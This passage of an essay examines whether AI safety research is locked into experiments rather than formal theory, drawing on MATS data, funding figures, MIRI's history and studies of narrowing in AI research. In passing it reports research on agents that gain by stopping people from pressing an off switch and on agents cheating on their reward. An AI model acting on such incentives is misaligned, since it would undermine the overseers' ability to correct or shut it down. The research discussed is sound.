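3. Bob has some small but tangible outputs and feels that he is making progress.
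4. Alice leaves for technical governance. Had she stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed the lack of results and stopped paying her.
5. Bob carries on, and his funders renew his grant. They can easily see that he has produced something but can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer.
6. The same thing happens to many Alices and Bobs, and most of the field ends up working on easier problems.

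An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could work. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and only those who get a presentable result within one grant receive another. If the chance of a result is 10% on hard problems and 80% on easier ones, about 5 people will be left on hard problems after one round and about 40 on easier ones. After two rounds, about 32 people will still be working on easier problems and probably nobody on hard ones.

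Wentworth adds two further pressures. First, the head of an AI company who wants to win a race and also needs a safety strategy will prefer the thinker whose views seem compatible with racing. Second, a researcher who glimpses the core of a hard problem sees no way to begin, turns back to something easier by reflex and justifies the choice afterwards. This second claim is difficult to test, since Wentworth expects the researcher to find a new justification whenever someone refutes the old one.

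The model isn't specific to mathematics, so it is relevant to method only to the extent that formal work takes longer to produce something presentable. MATS says it does, but still expects its theory fellows to finish a paper, report or formal result within the programme. Many continue refining that work afterwards.

MATS makes the selection less harsh by funding extensions of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of the fellows who apply get one, based on the research potential they have shown, compared with 10% in the example. But someone in Alice's position, who has concluded that she is making no progress, may never apply.

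### Is it just good prioritisation?

One reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that much of what he criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, those on which work is likely to succeed. Whether this is right depends on how much the harder problems are worth. In the same invented example, working on an easier problem that is worth 1 if solved has an expected value of 0.8, so a hard problem with a 10% chance of success must be worth more than 8 to be the better choice. If it is worth 5, Alice was right to give up and Bob's funders were right to renew his grant, but if it is worth 20, the field is losing most of the expected value it could produce.

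In both cases, the selection process leaves the same people in the field, because it doesn't depend on how valuable a solution would be. So the reviewer may be right about which problems researchers should work on, even if Wentworth is right about how they came to work on them. His model only rules out assuming that the easy problems must be the right ones because so many people have chosen them.

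The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's comment that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On this view, expecting better of AI safety means holding it to a very high standard. Another reviewer found the description of how researchers seek out easy problems insightful, but disliked the assumption that research must start from one big problem and work backwards. He thought people with good enough research taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

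The critical reviewer complains that Wentworth misdescribes MATS scholars, which can partly be checked. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He says these clubs supply fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates, and his Alice and Bob come straight from a computer science course at a middling university.

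MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same set of unsigned analyses, has a table in which the share of applicants at doctoral level rises from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share at bachelor's level falls from 44% to 35%. (The written summary reports the opposite trend, and the figures for the tenth cohort are incomplete.) By the table's figures, nearly two thirds of applicants to the ninth cohort were at master's or doctoral level. Those admitted were probably at least as well qualified, since they were selected partly for research skill. At ARENA, seven of the 29 participants were doctoral students or had recently finished a doctorate.

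The reviewer therefore seems right that Alice and Bob are not typical. This affects Wentworth's main claim less, because the skill he requires is roughly that of a physics postdoc, and he says a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, isn't enough. Counting degrees can't refute that, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. Some supervisors of mathematical work require less. One MATS stream, whose projects include heuristic explanations for mathematical statements and the theory of heuristic arguments, asks for a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top 20 university. A newcomer at that level could at least begin this kind of mathematical research, whether or not she ever made progress on the problems Wentworth cares about.

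### What safety teams want

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments and develop ideas within an established agenda. Connectors create new research paradigms. Amplifiers manage projects and support other people's research. Technical organisations strongly preferred iterators, although MATS thinks that training people who can set agendas may do the field more good.

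Employers had similar preferences in early 2024, when MATS carried out the 31 interviews reported in Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The safety teams of large AI companies and the smallest non-profits put iterators first, while organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers even more than iterators. None of the four types of organisation in MATS's summary ranked connectors first.

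This preference favors people who are good at experiments and fit into somebody else's agenda. A theorist who wants to develop a new formal framework would be at a disadvantage on both counts.

A shortage of senior researchers adds to this pressure. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and try hard to avoid hiring mistakes. According to MATS, they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate or a strong recommendation from a colleague they know. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, as saying that an applicant he already knows is much easier to assess than a stranger.

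References of this kind are a source of increasing returns. Suppose there are 90 senior experimentalists and 10 senior theorists, and each can supervise two newcomers a year and later vouch for them. Each year, 180 newcomers would get a trusted reference for experimental work and 20 for formal work, even if the theorists' students were just as good. Some of the 180 would later become supervisors themselves. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The survey was voluntary, and its respondents were probably more successful than the average alumnus.

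A fellowship can be tied very directly to an employer. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes an Anthropic stream, focused largely on experimental research, in which Anthropic's researchers pitch projects to fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Many fellows get further funding to finish their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper, and people from the stream often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. This path is attractive to newcomers, and there is no obviously comparable set of employers for someone who proves theorems.

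Competition probably makes quick, visible results more valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, a large number for a small field. It also estimates, from unpublished research, that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This figure doesn't separate experimental from formal work, so it can't show whether people who trained in one later took up the other. An earlier MATS analysis found that 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. One described their work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as "prosaic agent foundations", so the fellowship can lead to something like formal work.

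Jacob Hilton made a larger change in research direction. He studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, which looks for people with strong mathematics to help develop theoretical explanations of neural networks. But he is only one person, and a senior one, so his move is limited evidence about new researchers.

### Models, computing power and money

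Companies can offer newcomers access to frontier models that universities cannot. Transformer reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a model's developer can study all of its workings. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and some feel their research is less relevant without access. Access varies within companies, and some employees have little more than academics do. But the belief that they need to join a company can still attract researchers, even if the access then disappoints them.

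Access to a frontier model is of very little use to someone working on agent foundations, so companies compete hardest for people who already want to run experiments. Those who join gain experience that is hard to use elsewhere. Pay also draws researchers to companies. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Working at a company has drawbacks too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. This affects which topics researchers choose within experimental work, and it might even make formal work more attractive, since theorems about idealised agents seldom make a company's products look bad.

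Proof-based research should cost less than experiments, because a theorist can manage with a salary and a whiteboard. Fellowships remove most of that advantage for participants by covering computing costs. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. An experimenter who uses the full budget costs the programme at least $22,400 a month, enough to pay three theorists, but she would not see that tradeoff because she pays nothing extra herself.

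Much of this money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals concerned with advanced AI. It supports ARENA and MATS, and is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that reports this figure. The total covers far more than technical research, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments and how much to theory.

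Funding and fashion can move people between agendas. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics cited in Transformer, said in 2024 that some language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

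A dominant funder also makes the field less like Arthur's market, where adopters choose separately. Coefficient Giving could decide at once to pay for theory mentors, their students and several years of salaries. This concentration of money may have helped build up experimental work, but it also makes changing methods easier if the funder thinks the change is worthwhile.

### If experiments become cheaper still

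MATS's interviewees said AI systems were already changing their work. Some teams at the leading companies reported that their processes had changed completely within three years. Teams are also beginning to use agents that build whole software features unaided. Experienced engineers gain more from these tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite.

Agents could widen the gap between the experimental and formal methods. A ten-week experimental project might take two weeks to plan, seven to code and run, and one to interpret. A ten-week formal project might take seven weeks to find the right definitions and three to prove the theorem. If agents cut the coding and running to one week, the experimental project takes four weeks. If they cut the proof to one week, the formal project still takes eight, and even instant proofs would leave it at seven.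 In Wentworth's model, Bob would then finish two projects in the time Alice needs for one.

The example assumes that agents help less with definitions than with code. A group of mentors on the theory track at MATS argues that AI companies mostly train models on skills such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, and that models may therefore improve much less at conceptual tasks, which are hard to verify and have no clear right answer. The group wants to improve models at these tasks deliberately. If it succeeds, automation could speed up formal work as well.

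Employers might also learn less from a candidate's experimental paper if anyone with an AI subscription can produce a competent one in a week. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily work of iteration. They also expect less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. A newcomer with an original formal idea might then find a job more easily than now. But a connector can just as well invent a new kind of experiment, and employers used to judging experiments may recognise such ideas more easily than formal ones.

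When a reader asked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted demand, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the broad types still seemed sound. It added that the companies want iterators for now, but acknowledged that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. Students who train for today's vacancies may therefore be preparing for the jobs that will disappear first.

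## What happened to agent foundations and other formal approaches?

AI safety researchers have changed method before. In the mid-2010s, a large share of the technical work consisted of definitions and proofs about idealised agents, and much of it came from one small non-profit in Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A decade later, most of the field was running experiments on neural networks. So the objector can't claim that the field's method never changes. The more important questions are how that change happened and whether reversing it would be as easy.

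### MIRI's years of theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such systems safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

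Its best-known results from the following years are these:

- In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that relies on proof has trouble proving that an equally capable successor is trustworthy.
- In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues showed that several obvious ways to give an agent an off switch fail, because the agent gains either by stopping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it.
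- In the same year Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves without contradiction.
- In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy or accurate prediction of its own reasoning.

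Logical induction is a good example of how this kind of work succeeds or fails. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain distant digit of pi is a 7. Until someone computes the digit, 10 cents is a reasonable price. Garrabrant and his colleagues treated probabilities as prices like this and described an algorithm for setting them. They proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited sum. From this they derived many other properties, for instance that each price approaches a fixed value over time. The algorithm is far too slow to use. Because the result is a theorem, someone could have shown it to be wrong by finding an error in the proof, but not by running an experiment on a language model.

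### The first change of method

The move towards machine learning began in about 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed problems that researchers could study in ordinary learning systems, such as agents finding ways to cheat on their reward. A year later Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and his co-authors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. Both papers gave machine-learning researchers something to work on with skills they already had.

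MIRI also changed its methods. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on new, engineering-heavy research directions, most of which it kept private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans, and supported agent foundations on a smaller scale.

MIRI, an organisation known for theorems, had thus turned to engineering within four years of making theory its main work. This is evidence against lock-in, but MIRI was unusually free to change direction. Unlike a young researcher on a one-year grant, it has reserves, which one of its staff later said it can usually shift between projects. The same person explained that it looks for donors who will fund varied and speculative projects without a detailed case for each.

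At least three people also switched between formal and experimental work, all of them after becoming established researchers. Christiano went from reflective oracles to experiments with human feedback, and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on theory again. Jacob Hilton also moved towards proof, going from experiments at OpenAI to running ARC. Alex Turner proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power, then worked on shard theory, the idea that many small, context-dependent influences control a trained agent's behaviour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the successors of shard theory as "now more of an empirical ML agenda", and Turner has since worked on steering Google's Gemini models.

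How strongly the 2016 change counts against lock-in depends on whether the relevant field is AI safety or AI as a whole. Formal work was the established method within AI safety, and researchers still moved away from it. But deep learning was already dominant in AI as a whole and had the software, the conferences and the salaries, so a safety researcher who took up machine learning was joining the larger group. Increasing returns make that kind of move easy, which doesn't show that the reverse move would be easy too. The change shows that researchers can abandon a method, but it is much weaker evidence that they could now abandon machine learning.

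### The end of MIRI's team

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Most of MIRI's researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected.

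One staff member dissented in a note to the announcement. He thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and he wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and apply its agent foundations experience to work on safety standards.

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in the middle of that year. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but they decided to part ways with it. One critic found it odd that MIRI, if its plan was to buy time, would not support research that could use that time. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders collectively didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. He himself thought it was good that the research existed.

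MIRI's leaders thought most of the field, including the experimental part, was working on problems beside the point, so a new preference for experiments was not why they closed the team. The closure removed the best-known employer in agent foundations without adding anyone to machine learning, and it was not a second conversion to empirical work.

Some supporters of the team were hopeful because a separate group could set its own agenda and control its own budget, and it might attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics. One of these supporters had drafted an open letter against the closure, partly because he wanted theorists to be ready if AI systems became able to help with their research. After talking to the team, he decided that independence would be healthier and began helping it look for a legal sponsor.

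### Where the theorists went

Independent work was hard to fund. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski reported that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found a grant. The decision about the team's future had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applications had taken more since then. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, though he did not expect it to become his main income.

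People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to go on with roughly the same research instead of turning to something else. His main subject is what he calls tiling agents, and it goes back to the result of 2013. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *T* and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to know that whatever *T* proves is true, which means proving, for each relevant statement *φ*,

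if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*.

By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only for statements *φ* that it already proves. An agent that reasons with *T* therefore can't prove in general that a successor using *T* will prove only true statements. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but each later successor would then need a weaker system than the one before. Demski looks for conditions under which an agent that can modify itself would keep its safety-relevant properties, and under which people could justifiably trust an AI system.

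Demski also decided to work more openly. He felt burned out by secret research, which he thinks goes more slowly because it gets less feedback. By the end of 2025, Arb Research had a separate entry for tiling agents that named only Demski and listed four outputs, so he had at least been able to continue.

Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to give MIRI's former team an institutional home. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several team members and received relatively small grants. The organisers still expected people to apply for money individually, and were looking for someone to make AFFINE more structured. The hope that other funders would step in once the team had left MIRI was therefore only partly fulfilled.

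Theorists have a place to meet at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment held in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025. Wentworth called it one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. One of its organisers was flattered but uneasy, because he also found sparse autoencoders exciting and didn't want the conference to become one side in a culture war. He considers mathematical work neglected and possibly crucial, but admits that it may come too late or never produce results.

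Other groups were never part of MIRI and have carried on. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to define mathematically what an intelligent agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned with another. A central difficulty is that the world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent can hold, so Kosoy and her collaborators let the agent use sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, then prove limits on how badly it can do. The equivalent of three people worked on the agenda full-time in both 2024 and 2025, and over that period its list of funders grew to include the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

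ARC's agenda, heuristic explanations, has probably changed the most. Its advantage over sampling would matter most for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, whereas a good argument from the model's weights might still give a usable estimate of the risk. ARC reports in an update that a new idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, has given it many concrete technical problems to work on over about 15 months, and that solving some of them has clarified its larger aims. Dávid Matolcsi, whom the 2024 survey listed among ARC's theorists, had earlier published a critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, but much of what ARC now considers central came later.

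### Public money for theory

Until recently, formal approaches received little funding. For 2023 and 2024 together, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding of $1.7 million for ARC's theory work, $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail (Alex Altair's agent foundations group) and $55,000 for a project on getting an AI system to work out its own objective. The total is about $1.9 million, nearly 90% of it for ARC, compared with $6.4 million for control research at Redwood alone.

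Two British programmes have increased the scale of formal work. One is Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, set up in 2024 with £59 million. The plan was for one group of researchers to develop a mathematical language for describing a part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and for stating which outcomes are unacceptable. A second group would train AI systems to propose actions along with a proof that these stay within the stated limits, and a third would test the combined system on real problems. A simple checker would verify the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI system that wrote it, but people would still have to trust the mathematical description of the grid, which critics tend to doubt.

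ARIA has funded more than verification. Arb Research lists it as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda and of Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but doesn't pursue goals. According to a note in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, ARIA supported Kosoy's work on guaranteed-safe AI, and only indirectly her own learning-theoretic agenda. A theorist can evidently get this funding if part of her research fits the programme.

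The UK AI Security Institute launched the second programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants. The call for proposals covered complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, but also interpretability and other experimental subjects, so the total is an upper limit on what the project will spend on formal work.

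The institute's own theorists work on what Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees. They think it may be too hard to verify a real AI system completely, so they try to prove that a safety procedure would work if it had enough good data, training and computing power. For debate between AI systems, a theorist can try to prove that the honest side has a winning strategy that doesn't need vastly more computation than the dishonest side's. Researchers then need experiments to find out whether training actually produces debaters who find that strategy, and they can use the theorem to identify which assumption to test.

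These programmes are close to the test of targeted funding described earlier. If formal work grows quickly once it offers well-paid positions, a lack of positions was probably holding it back. It is too early to tell, because the latest count of researchers ended before the Alignment Project announced its first grants. The grants also went to a mixture of methods, so growth in the number of theorists would have to be distinguished from growth in the number of experimenters with theoretical collaborators.

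### How many people do formal work?

Arb Research's 2025 edition lists nine entries under theory and gives headcounts for eight. The learning-theoretic agenda has 3 FTEs, asymptotic guarantees has 5 to 10, and the other six have 1 to 10 each, for a total of 14 to 73. The ninth entry, agent foundations, has no headcount. If it also had 1 to 10 FTEs, which would fit the eight people named there, the total would be 15 to 83.

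Guaranteed-safe AI, which aims for proofs, is listed under a different heading with 10 to 100 FTEs. Two other entries, with 10 to 50 FTEs each, cover groups that test a mathematical theory on neural networks. One is for learning dynamics and includes Timaeus, and the other is for the geometry of representations and includes Simplex.

| What counts as formal work | FTEs in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Theory entries | 15–83 |
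| Theory entries and guaranteed-safe AI | 25–183 |
| Both of these, and mathematical theories tested on networks | 45–283 |

These are sums of rough guesses, and the real numbers are probably well below the upper ends, since Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Wentworth under two other theory entries. Some of the work listed isn't formal either. The nine entries have 65 outputs, about 8% of the survey's 800 links, but these include essays without a theorem. One of Altair's own posts is titled *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*.

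Even the broadest count is well below that of the largest experimental agendas. Arb Research estimates that the teams improving models' behaviour through further training have more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", nearly twice the highest figure in the last row.

For comparison, the theory entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* add up to 13.5 to 85.5 FTEs. This total excludes research on cooperation among AI systems, which the 2025 edition treats separately. It includes the descendants of shard theory, although they had become largely empirical. Without them, the range would be 12.5 to 75.5. Either way, the figures don't show growth or decline between 2024 and 2025. The 2023 numbers are too patchy to extend the comparison far. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists 3 FTEs for the theory of how powerful agents behave and about 2 for natural abstractions,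 the hypothesis that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts. The later editions list 1 to 10 for each, which could mean growth or no change.

If formal work stayed the same size while the field grew by about 20% in a year, its share of the field fell by a sixth. Three such years would reduce its share by about 42% without any theorist leaving.

Agendas within formal work change quickly too. Only four of the eleven theory entries from 2024 continued under much the same description in 2025: the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, the theory of powerful agents' behaviour, and ARC's work. Dovetail's researchers appeared under agent foundations, and other lines of work moved to new headings or dropped out. Formal researchers can evidently change agenda while still writing definitions and proofs, just as experimenters can while still training networks, so turnover is a poor guide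 to lock-in for both groups.

### Recovery or absorption?

Timaeus and Simplex are the hard cases. Their researchers use mathematics that most machine-learning engineers never learn, but they test it on trained networks.

Timaeus builds on singular learning theory, which describes how a learning system chooses among possible solutions as it sees more data. For *n* examples, the theory gives each kind of solution an approximate cost of

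*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the average error per example and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. The system favours whichever solution has the lower cost. Suppose a simple solution has *L* = 0.10 and *λ* = 10, and a complicated one has *L* = 0.09 and *λ* = 40 (the numbers are invented). After 1,000 examples the complicated solution saves 10 in error but costs about 207 more in complexity, so the simple one wins. After 100,000 examples it saves 1,000 and costs only about 345 more, so the complicated one wins. The theory therefore predicts fairly sudden changes as learning proceeds. Timaeus's researchers estimate *λ* while a real network trains and look for such changes, in the hope of catching a dangerous ability or goal as it forms.

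Simplex starts from computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with prediction. Suppose a machine with a few hidden states emits a stream of symbols. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would track the probability of each hidden state. A plot of all the sets of probabilities the observer could arrive at often forms an intricate fractal, whose shape can be calculated before any network is trained. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and their colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on such streams and found the predicted shape in the networks' activations.

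One could call this a recovery of formal work, since the theory came first, it made a precise prediction, and producing it required mathematical training. Some of the work in these entries, such as *Programs as Singularities*, is mainly mathematics. One could equally call it absorption, in which formal ideas survive only if they can explain something about a neural network. Shai argues that researchers who disagree with the mainstream should put their ideas into a concrete experiment or model, partly to convince others and partly to check themselves, because it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. That is sensible advice, and it also gives theorists a reason to choose problems they can test on networks.

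The definition of a research method used so far depends on how people check their results, which is enough to classify most of this work. Simplex's work and most of Timaeus's are empirical because their main claims depend on the results of experiments. If the fractal had not appeared in the activations, Simplex's theorems would still have been true, but its claim about transformers would have failed. ARC's work is formal because it requires proofs of accuracy. Kosoy's agenda is also formal, since a counterexample would refute one of her theorems but a language model's behaviour would not.

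This choice greatly changes the trend. Timaeus dates from 2023 and Simplex from 2024. If they and similar groups count as formal, the formal approaches have gained a new branch of 20 to 100 FTEs within a few years, possibly larger than everything under the theory heading. MIRI's closure of its team then looks like a small loss in a period of recovery. If they count as empirical, formal work on the theory side has not grown while the rest of the field has, and the only clear growth is in guaranteed-safe AI, which received public money.

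The narrower count fits the objector's worry better, because the worry is about questions that experiments on networks can't settle, such as whether an agent can trust its successor. A new group that tests its mathematics on transformers doesn't help answer them. But these groups may still make the experimental method easier to leave. They give mathematicians salaries, colleagues and a reputation inside AI safety, and someone who has spent three years on singular learning theory would lose much less by turning to pure theory than an engineer who has spent three years building test environments. If Laudan was right that a science can replace its method piece by piece, the change would probably start in these mixed groups.

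### AI-written mathematics

Theorists may soon need fewer colleagues to produce the same number of proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The results that drew attention were in pure mathematics, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI has announced no comparable effort on alignment theory, and theorists elsewhere can't attempt one with this model until they have access to it.

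The closest example in safety research so far is in guaranteed-safe AI. Arb Research lists a benchmark for "vericoding", in which an AI system writes a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. Automatic proof clearly helps here, because people write the specification and a computer can check the rest. ARC's problems might also suit such a model, since its researchers have turned part of their agenda into precise conjectures. The performance bounds in Kosoy's work might suit one too.

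Agent foundations would probably benefit later. Demski thinks the bottleneck in AI safety is confusion about basic concepts, such as human values. A model that proves theorems can't settle whether a definition captures what people mean by trust, but it could quickly derive what the definition implies. Suppose a theorist has ten candidate definitions, and it takes her a month to discover that one of them has an absurd consequence. With a good automatic prover, she might rule out nine in an afternoon. Formal work would then have something close to the quick feedback that draws people to experiments, and a newcomer could have a result to show within her first grant.

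## Have other sciences kept one method while their topics changed quickly?

AI research itself has kept one method while its topics changed quickly. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the field's dominant method after 2012, while researchers applied it to a growing range of problems.

The evidence on methods comes from Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, which draws on interviews with 45 researchers, officials and executives and a keyword search for five approaches in 90,000 papers from leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, the leading approach kept changing. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and another family of Bayesian models in the 2000s. In 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply. Output on the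 other methods stayed roughly level, and their share fell because the field was growing so fast. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that takes up Koch and Peterson's argument, therefore overstates the decline when it describes the rivals as having rapidly faded away. Formal work in AI safety may have lost share in the same way.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of topics instead. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints and used an algorithm to group the words of the abstracts into more than 550 usable topics. They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers spread over the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two. On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. The second gave a smoother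 curve that levelled off earlier. The results were much the same when they defined AI differently, used another algorithm, or drew an equal number of papers from each year.

Klinger and colleagues stress the stagnation after 2017, as their title suggests. The earlier rise matters more to the objector, because it came just as deep learning was gaining a clear lead over rival methods. An invented example shows how a field's topics can become more varied while its methods become less so. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 papers are about images and 40 about language, and four methods have 25 papers each. A few years later, four topics have 25 papers each, and 85 of the papers use a single method, with 5 for each of the others. The chance that two random papers share a topic has fallen from 52% to 25%, while the chance that they share a method has risen from 25% to 73%.

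The real data do not separate topics from methods so cleanly, because some of the topics are subjects, such as medical scans, and others are techniques, such as Gaussian processes. Klinger and colleagues add that diversity is not always a good sign, since some academics may have kept using older methods because they lacked the skills or equipment for newer ones. They also did not test whether anyone would later regret the concentration on deep learning.

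Klinger and colleagues found that companies covered a narrower range of topics than other institutions. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. A regression across 188 organisations supports this less strongly, as only five of its 18 estimates of the difference are clearly distinguishable from zero. Papers with a company author had about 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest, and a gap of roughly two to one remained after allowing for year, topic and number of institutions. Companies might therefore steer what others work on, though Klinger and colleagues present this as speculation. Companies' influence could be greater in AI safety, where they employ some of the largest experimental teams.

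Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of techniques across the sciences, finds that deep learning and AI have grown faster than total research output in all four broad domains since 2015. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has stagnated or lost ground, but it remains well established in medicine, where researchers validate results differently. A community with its own way of checking results can apparently keep a method long after another has become dominant elsewhere, as AI safety's theorists have done with proof.

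### Did benchmarks cause the narrowing?

Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks helped bring about the rise of deep learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as having a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a score, and a public ranking of models.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know what his small speech-recognition budget was achieving. He proposed that researchers compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, although linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

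This episode counts against the view that a field cannot change its method. Within about three years, one funder with little money introduced a new way of judging results, and the results favoured a method that many experts looked down on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* agrees that DARPA's authority and resources helped move AI from symbolic rules to machine learning. But investment in rule-based "expert systems" was also collapsing, so researchers had less to lose by accepting DARPA's terms than ten years earlier.

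Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later made the field conservative. Once reviewers at a leading conference expect a record score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best system. This incentive stays the same when the task changes from translation to recognising objects. An AI safety researcher faces a similar incentive if reviewers expect every new technique to beat simple ones on a current language model.

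Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, though, because several methods competed on them for about 25 years before one took over. Koch and Peterson say that limited data and computing power had kept the methods roughly equal, and that theory and peer review still rewarded other virtues, such as simplicity. It is also unclear how much benchmarks caused the changes that came with them. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of research on language processing, some participants traced benchmarks to an influx of methods from statistics and machine learning. Others saw them as a way to organise a community that had grown too large for its members to all know each other. If the second group is right, growth led to benchmarks, and AI safety might come to rely on them more as it grows, whatever its funders want.

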